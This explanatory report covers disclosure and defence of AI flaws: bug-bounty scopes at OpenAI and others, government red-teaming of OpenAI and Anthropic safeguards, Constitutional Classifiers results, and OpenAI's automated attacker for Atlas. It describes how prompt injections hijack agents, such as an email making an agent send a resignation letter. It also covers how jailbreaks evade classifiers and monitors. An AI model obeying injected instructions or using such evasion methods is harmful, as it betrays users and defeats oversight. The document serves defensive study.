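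The evidence suggests that Microsoft blocked this attack and some similar ones but left the underlying weakness in place. For several other reports, Microsoft has said that the behaviour could no longer be reproduced, which is also a claim about particular attacks. Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to take that view, and its team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. Copilot may have become harder to attack while the search for flaws became more thorough. But Microsoft had said that it protects against whole classes of flaw, and that is hard to accept for prompt injection after three more zero-click leaks in the same product.

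Microsoft fixed some of the flaws faster this time. Punto Informatico reports that Cato notified Microsoft of the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the first on 17 September, 28 to 50 days after being notified, and the other two on 11 and 15 November, after 83 to 109 days. Only the first had a public CVE record when Infosecurity Magazine covered the findings. The identifiers for the other two were still marked "reserved", so customers who wanted to know what had been wrong had to read Cato's report.

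## OpenAI's bug bounties: which flaws count

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI runs two public ones, one for security and one for safety. A researcher who finds a way to read strangers' ChatGPT conversations can earn a large reward, but one who gets the model to write malicious code normally earns nothing. OpenAI says this is because engineers can't fix such a jailbreak the way they fix a bug. Some researchers who test models dispute this and also object to the terms on which OpenAI pays for certain jailbreaks.

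### Security and safety

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, launched in April 2023, runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It rewarded almost as many reports in the third year as in the first two. The higher top reward announced in March 2025 may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI had also released more products for them to test. Neither total includes rejected reports.

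This programme covers conventional security vulnerabilities. Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2025, the content of a model's prompts and responses is "strictly out of scope" unless it has a verifiable security impact on one of the company's services. That excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Running code in ChatGPT's sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant for that purpose, doesn't count either, though breaking out of it would. OpenAI directs people with model problems to a feedback form and doesn't pay for those reports.

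The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, accepts some reports that the security programme excludes. Much of it covers agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf, such as a browser that clicks and types for them. Researchers can report third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. They can also report model outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. These last two categories protect OpenAI at least as much as its users, although effective bans also keep known abusers away from the model.

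OpenAI still excludes general jailbreaks, giving the examples of getting a model to be rude or to return information that anyone could find with a search engine. A flaw outside the listed categories may earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

OpenAI runs private campaigns that pay for jailbreaks related to certain severe harms. In July 2026 it turned one of these into a standing programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

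| | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty | Bio Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security vulnerabilities | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Universal jailbreaks of biological safeguards |
| Top reward before bonuses | $100,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| Access | Public | Public | By application, under an NDA |

OpenAI's security and safety teams triage reports together and may move a report between the two public programmes, "depending on scope and ownership". Ownership presumably means which team at OpenAI is responsible for the faulty part. A researcher who picks the wrong programme should therefore still reach the right engineers.

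The choice of programme can affect the reward, however. Suppose an email like EchoLeak's gets a ChatGPT agent to send the user's files to an attacker. This flaw fits both the safety programme, which covers hijacked agents, and the security programme, which covers unauthorised access to data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top safety reward at $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw reported with clear recommendations for fixing it. A critical security finding can now earn four times as much before bonuses. OpenAI's announcement gives no rule for a flaw that fits both programmes.

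### The 50% rule

A hijacked agent counts under the safety programme only if the attack works at least half the time. This makes reports quicker to check. An engineer who tries a 50% attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, whereas attacks that rarely work take many more tries to confirm. Developers have good reason to save that time. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that curl, an open-source software project, ended its bounties in January 2026 because it was receiving so many unreliable reports, some written with AI.

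The threshold is much too high as a measure of danger, though. An attack with a 10% success rate falls far short of it, yet has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. The attacker can also try many targets instead of one. If 10,000 agents visit a webpage whose hidden instruction works on 5% of them, it hijacks about 500. The rule excludes that attack but admits one that works 60% of the time on a page with 100 visitors, which hijacks about 60.

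The success rate is also hard to measure. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many tries a researcher must make. If she makes ten independent tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. OpenAI may also update the model between her test and its own, so an attack she accurately reported as succeeding 55% of the time may no longer qualify.

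Under a better rule, researchers would report the number of tries and successes, and OpenAI would weigh the success rate against the cost of each attempt and the number of people exposed. This would mean more work for OpenAI on each report, but it could limit that work by asking for a recorded test of, say, 100 tries whenever the success rate is below half. Microsoft's severity table, by comparison, sets no minimum success rate for a prompt injection.

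### The rewards of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced higher rewards for its security programme. Measured by the middle of each range, rewards for flaws rated from medium to critical rose more than fourfold on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or the programming interface can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for exceptional findings stays at $100,000, so only bonuses can raise a reward above that.

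These reward a high-quality report, a researcher's record with the programme, and work on newly launched features during short campaigns. OpenAI's largest example combines all three:

$100,000 × 1.30 (new feature) × 1.15 (report quality) × 1.15 (loyalty) = $171,925

Punto Informatico gives the multipliers for a new feature and for quality, and the $171,925 total implies a multiplier of 1.15 for the highest of the five loyalty tiers. The same multipliers apply to OpenAI's other example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. That flaw used to earn $6,500, but at the new base of $30,000 it would earn $51,577, nearly eight times as much. Both totals are illustrations, and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not paid anyone $171,925.

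The quality bonus makes sense because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can use it, so engineers can start repairing it sooner. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify by the value of the report, because in the largest example a newcomer would receive $22,425 less than a veteran for the same work. OpenAI may hope the loyalty bonus will keep skilled researchers from moving to other programmes or selling what they find.

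OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Without that promise, people who reported flaws promptly in October would have earned less than if they had waited.

### After OpenAI accepts a report

OpenAI must still fix the flaws it pays people to find. Its *The defender’s window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system in which engineers use the company's models to investigate findings. The system merges duplicate reports, tests whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and gives every finding a verified owner. It tests patches before sending them to reviewers and retests each fix once it is live. This covers most of a feedback loop, including the steps where reports often get lost. OpenAI calls the retest independent, which probably means that it is separate from the engineers'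 own work, not that an outsider does it.

When a vulnerability receives a CVE, OpenAI promises to list the identifier on a public page, link it to an advisory and credit the reporter on request. The security programme's rules require researchers to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report.

OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it reports flaws to others. Its outbound policy lets it publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, the vendor is not acting with proper diligence. The bounty rules include no such exception for a researcher who thinks OpenAI is too slow. Finders outside a bounty can press a vendor by setting a deadline, as Project Zero does. A researcher who accepts OpenAI's bounty terms gives up that option in return for the chance of a reward and a promise that OpenAI won't take legal action over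 good-faith testing.

### What 264 vendors accept

OpenAI's exclusions are fairly typical. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and a standard file in which websites list security contacts. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

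The researchers then counted how often these policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
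| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%. The counts are so small that if one company began accepting jailbreaks, the share that accepts them would rise from 27% to 36%. The percentages also exclude companies that did not mention the flaw. Of all 264 vendors, about 4% explicitly accept prompt injection and about 1% jailbreaks.

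Vendors most readily accept a flaw when their policies define it by the harm to security. File theft, for example, counts whether the attacker used a database bug or a hidden instruction. Vendors are more cautious when the policy describes a technique or the content of an answer. A researcher who finds a prompt injection that leaks data may therefore do better to report it as a data leak.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive because these companies clarify how to report AI flaws. This group includes Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI at the time offered only an unpaid alternative channel for model problems. Another 115 are silent, meaning they have a way to report vulnerabilities but have not updated their policies for AI. They call the remaining 103 "restrictive", which is misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel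 and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

All of this concerns written policy, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. A company with a generous policy may also ignore the reports it receives. The researchers could not see private bounties or internal testing, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety programme.

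### Whether a jailbreak is reportable

OpenAI argues that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. Google has similarly told researchers that abuse risks are often inherent in a product's features, and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters.

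The argument is partly persuasive. Similar flaws kept appearing after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, and a jailbreak may not even involve a data route that can be closed. Paying a bounty for every successful wording could also become very expensive. If 1,000 different wordings exploit the same weakness, paying even $200 for each would cost $200,000 and might still leave the weakness unfixed.

But OpenAI's own biology bounty avoids this problem. It pays in full only for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined challenge, so a researcher can't collect $50,000 for each small change of wording. The reward is also higher than the usual limit for a critical security flaw. OpenAI evidently thinks it can learn from such a report, even if no engineer can fix the flaw by changing one line of code.

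Google also argues for excluding jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. This is persuasive when the result is a rude poem, but not when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session and never agreed to the test. The spell-checker comparison fails here too, because correcting a threatening letter doesn't give its writer a skill he lacked, as weapon instructions can.

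Whether a developer should pay for a jailbreak is also a separate question from whether it should read the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a report to xAI, the maker of Grok, that received only an automated reply. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon.

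The pair also tried Google's reporting channels, which are built into its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they can't describe the method that produced it, and Google does not promise to act. This may be adequate for counting complaints about offensive answers, but it is of little use to somebody who has found one method that gets answers to hundreds of dangerous questions.

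Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at OpenAI, whose feedback form accepts reports of model problems and whose rules extend legal protection to people who research them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave have needed personal contacts at developers to get attention for their findings, which suggests that the official routes often don't reach the right team. They suspect that some companies prefer not to acknowledge reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. That is possible, but reports would also go unanswered if the safety team were small and overworked.

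Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor safety problems through a dedicated channel, but do not argue that vendors must pay for reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AI incidents they examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The true share may be lower, because the incidents come largely from press coverage, which probably favours embarrassing answers over quiet data theft. Even so, this is a large category of harm for companies to handle only through thumbs-down feedback.

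### Secrecy and grading

OpenAI's NDA for the biology programme covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. Anthropic opened its general bounty programme to the public in May 2026, but its bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons still requires an application and an NDA. Participants in that bounty must get Anthropic's express consent to discuss jailbreaks, even ones it has fixed.

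Some secrecy is necessary, because a working prompt for weapons instructions should not be on social media. But these terms also hide how many jailbreaks researchers found and how long the repairs took, and they make it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, which would give outsiders some idea of how well the safeguards work.

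Anthropic already allows more openness about jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, the company set up a reporting channel that anyone can use without signing an NDA. Researchers may tell other vendors what they found, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks of that model, but it shows that a developer can accept such reports from the public without demanding permanent silence. The details of a biological jailbreak may need stricter handling, but that hardly justifies permanently banning researchers from disclosing that it existed.

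Researchers also complain that vendors grade the findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A company pays less and looks better if it rates a flaw as minor. For its security programme, OpenAI at least starts from Bugcrowd's public ratings and promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades a report, but it makes the final decision at its "sole discretion".

Rewards for flaws that expose other people's chats show how much grading can matter. Punto Informatico lists a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, worth up to $100,000. It also reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as an attack that needed unusual conditions or reached few accounts. OpenAI is in the best position to know, which is why vendors want to do the grading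 themselves and why outsiders find their grades hard to challenge.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers could overrule the expert, but the company would have to include each such decision in published statistics. They also support a common severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had recently published this scale after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. No shared scale yet covers the biological jailbreaks for which OpenAI pays $50,000, and OpenAI alone decides how much to pay for a partial success.

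## Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic: repeated rounds of attack and repair

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic showed testers from the US and British governments safeguards that were still in development, explained how they worked, fixed the flaws the testers found, and let them attack again. By contrast, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to a developer usually sees only the finished product and may never learn what the developer changed.

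The American testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The British testers came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023. Companies take part voluntarily. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024. Most of what the public knows about the work comes from two posts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

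### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for a user on a computer, including on websites where the user is logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

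According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but its source is OpenAI's post, which attributes it to CAISI.) The mistake is easy to make, because a team that rates each weakness separately would probably give both a low priority.

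CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Microsoft took at least 90 days to repair EchoLeak. It helped that CAISI already knew whom to tell at OpenAI, whereas Microsoft lost time finding the right teams. OpenAI's flaws were probably also easier to fix, because CAISI's attack relied on two conventional software vulnerabilities. Engineers can stop such an attack by repairing ordinary code, even if the agent can still be hijacked.

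OpenAI does not specify which part of the attack it blocked, or whether CAISI tried the attack again afterwards. A retest would have taken little effort, because an attack that works half the time usually succeeds within a few tries. Without a retest result, readers know that OpenAI acted quickly but not how well the repair held. Users learned about the flaws in September, about two months after the July collaboration.

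### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

In May 2025 AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. Its team, which included specialists in both AI attacks and biosecurity, looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI describes this as ongoing work not tied to any one model's launch.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards. It also provided versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed, so the testers could see what a full answer to a dangerous question looks like. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse, so the testers knew what the safeguards were supposed to catch. They could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations to see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI also switched off some protections during tests so AISI could examine the others separately.

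The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI also used AISI's findings to build special configurations for later tests. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of repair.

Some repairs were product engineering. AISI had found settings that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them. Other repairs corrected how OpenAI's systems enforced its policies, though the company gives no example. In other cases OpenAI gave more training to its classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had discovered to test and improve its monitoring system.

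In Microsoft's terms, the new settings are a deterministic defence as long as nobody changes them, and the classifier training is a probabilistic one. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of repair, or make clear whether every report led to one.

According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the full moderation system became substantially stronger. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI, but an ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably be banned before finishing the jailbreak.

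That is an improvement, but it depends on OpenAI recognising the attacker. An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts will set off fewer flags on each, and one who develops the jailbreak on another company's model may set off hardly any until they try it on OpenAI's.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the first bounties

Anthropic's testers worked mostly on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company makes them. Staff write a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example prompts and answers of both kinds, in several languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.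 In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompts and another checked the model's answers.

Anthropic first offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for jailbreaking a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

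Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

In a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack the system, this time trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

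People took less than a week to defeat a system that had blocked over 95% of machine-generated attacks. The results differ because the automated test measured how often a fixed set of prompts worked, while the human participants could keep trying until they found something new. The human test is more informative for a weapons safeguard, because a single reliable jailbreak works for everyone who has a copy of it.

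Willison (2025) objected to how Anthropic defined success in the prototype's bounty. He thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This is a fair point, since someone planning a single attack doesn't need answers to every question. Anthropic partly addressed the objection in later tests by also counting jailbreaks that answered at least six of eight questions.

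In May 2025, Anthropic opened another bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. When it ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

### Patching the classifiers and rebuilding them

CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic fixed some of the flaws they found, including prompt injection vulnerabilities that let harmful content bypass early classifiers completely. It also made its classifiers better at recognising disguised harmful requests.

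A much larger change followed when the government testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection. Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness, rather than train the classifiers to recognise this jailbreak. CyberScoop attributes the decision to the jailbreak's severity, while Anthropic says a patch would have stopped only this one exploit.

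Anthropic's post does not describe the new structure. It was probably the one that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, since that design addresses the same sort of weakness and they thank both agencies for testing. In the old design, one classifier judged the question and another judged the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless separately even though the two together were not. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the question.

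This increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by 50%. Anthropic then reduced it in two steps. It first added a small classifier that checked every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the better classifier. The small classifier could raise many false alarms, because a false alarm led to a second check and not to a refusal. Anthropic later replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while writing its answer. The model has to produce these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

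Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Running cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
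| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic for the final design, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

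Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 0.38% is the shaky figure from early 2025. The first design in the table refused 0.073% of requests. The final design refuses about a third fewer than that, but slightly more than the two designs in between. All these percentages combine refusals of harmless requests with correct refusals of dangerous ones. A biologist whose legitimate work triggers the classifiers may be able to avoid them, because Anthropic exempts some vetted users from the restriction.

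It is less certain that the final design is harder to break than the two-stage design before it. If both had the same true rate of 0.0088 per 1,000, testers would find 1.74 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. The chance of their finding one or none would be

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48, or about 48%.

This assumes that attempts are independent and testers equally skilled. A result that would occur about half the time without any improvement is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence for judging question and answer together is stronger. The three designs that do so had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first design. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 for the last two designs. It also gave those testers practice questions and marking criteria, which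 should, if anything, have made the later designs easier to break.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty participants had not found one in the two-stage design either. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage design with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They do not name them or report whether the experts had a similar chance to attack the final design. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore good evidence that a safeguard can withstand the people who entered, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand a determined specialist team.

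Restructuring the safeguard still seems to have been the right decision, though jailbreaks remained possible. In the September post that announced the restructuring, Anthropic wrote that the government testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards at the time.

### What deeper access adds

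Most outside researchers see only whether an attack worked. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of the variations on an attack, independently of each other. An outsider gets through about once in 100 tries and learns little from the 99 failures. A tester who can switch off one filter gets through about once in 10 tries, can work out what the remaining filter misses, and can then test the other filter the same way.

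Anthropic went further in one respect by giving the government testers the classifiers' scores. Even when an attempt failed, testers could use the scores to see whether a change of wording had brought them closer to getting past the classifier. Anthropic also gave them details of the safeguards' architecture and a record of known vulnerabilities, so the testers did not waste weeks rediscovering those flaws. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

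Testers benefited from access to whole products as well as to their parts. The settings that let content bypass OpenAI's moderation did so without any classifier failing. Cunningham and colleagues likewise report that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier works perfectly. Anthropic would have missed these bugs if it had tested only the classifier.

Giving testers advantages that real attackers lack makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that attackers do not have the monitors' reasoning, the design details or an exemption from bans, so some of AISI's findings would have been much harder for them to make. In Anthropic's February test, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged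 all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attack.

However, real attackers may have advantages of their own, since they can take months and share what works. Many jailbreaks make the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker, but the size of this effect varies. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. An attacker who searched for longer might find one that reduces the model's capability even less.

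Giving testers deep access is worthwhile for a developer despite these problems of interpretation, because the aim is to find flaws before someone else does. The most useful result for the public would be that testers with such access failed to break the system, but neither company claimed that in September 2025.

### How much outsiders can check

After OpenAI repaired its system, AISI attacked it again as part of an agreed process. No outsider is known to have done this for Google or Microsoft in the earlier cases. Such retesting provides stronger feedback than a vendor's assurance that it has tested its own fix.

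However, the public has to rely on the companies for most of the results. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. It says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, as does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements".

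AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post but not in AISI's statement. OpenAI probably didn't misrepresent it, because AISI recommended the post to its readers. But OpenAI chose which parts of AISI's view to report and gave no success rates from before and after the repairs. Readers can't tell whether "substantially" means an attack took twice as long to develop or 50 times as long.

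Both posts flatter the companies that wrote them, as Google's newsletter on Vertex AI does. Anthropic deserves some credit, though, for publishing the table of later jailbreaks and the results of its public test, in which participants beat the classifiers. Readers can use those figures to question Anthropic's conclusions, but they cannot do the same with OpenAI's account of AISI's work.

The agencies could themselves publish a few numbers for each round without helping attackers: how many serious flaws were found, how many were fixed and retested, and how many hours the best attack took to develop. They would need the developers' agreement, since the developers can withdraw access.

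### The arrangements in late 2026

At first, the American side of the arrangement grew. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called both partnerships "ongoing".

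After that, the public could see less of the work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

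By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. It was still not publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

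The centre also has little legal protection against such changes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out its responsibilities, including managing its agreements with developers.

AISI has more money but less certain access to new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations without giving it to AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

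The request may delay AISI's testing without ending it, but a delay matters because the rounds take time. In 2025, AISI and OpenAI worked through weekly rounds for about three months before GPT-5 came out. If AISI receives a model only after the American review, the developer must either delay the release to fit in those rounds or repair the model while people are using it.

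## ChatGPT Atlas: automated attacks used to train the defence

Human testers can try only so many attacks, so OpenAI also trained a model to look for them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes how the company used this automated attacker on Atlas, a web browser it had launched for the Mac two months earlier. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT read webpages, clicked and typed on the user's behalf, and any page, email or calendar invitation it read could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI searched for injections that worked and trained the agent to resist them.

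### How the loop works

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which scores the results of a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits attacks on agents because an agent may take dozens of steps before it sends an email or a payment, and only the outcome shows whether the injection worked.

The attacker can rehearse an attack before committing to it:

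1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection in light of that record, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist.
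5. Engineers use the records to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions the agent receives, and other safeguards around the model.

The fourth step is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Here, the agent learns to ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the record of the agent's reasoning. OpenAI builds the attacker from its strongest models, so it should improve as they do. The company can also feed in techniques that it sees real attackers using.

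An automated attacker could also find flaws that outsiders have little reason to report. OpenAI's public bounty excludes injections that work less than half the time, but an automated attacker can run an injection hundreds of times and detect one that works only 5% of the time.

### What the December post establishes

In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas.

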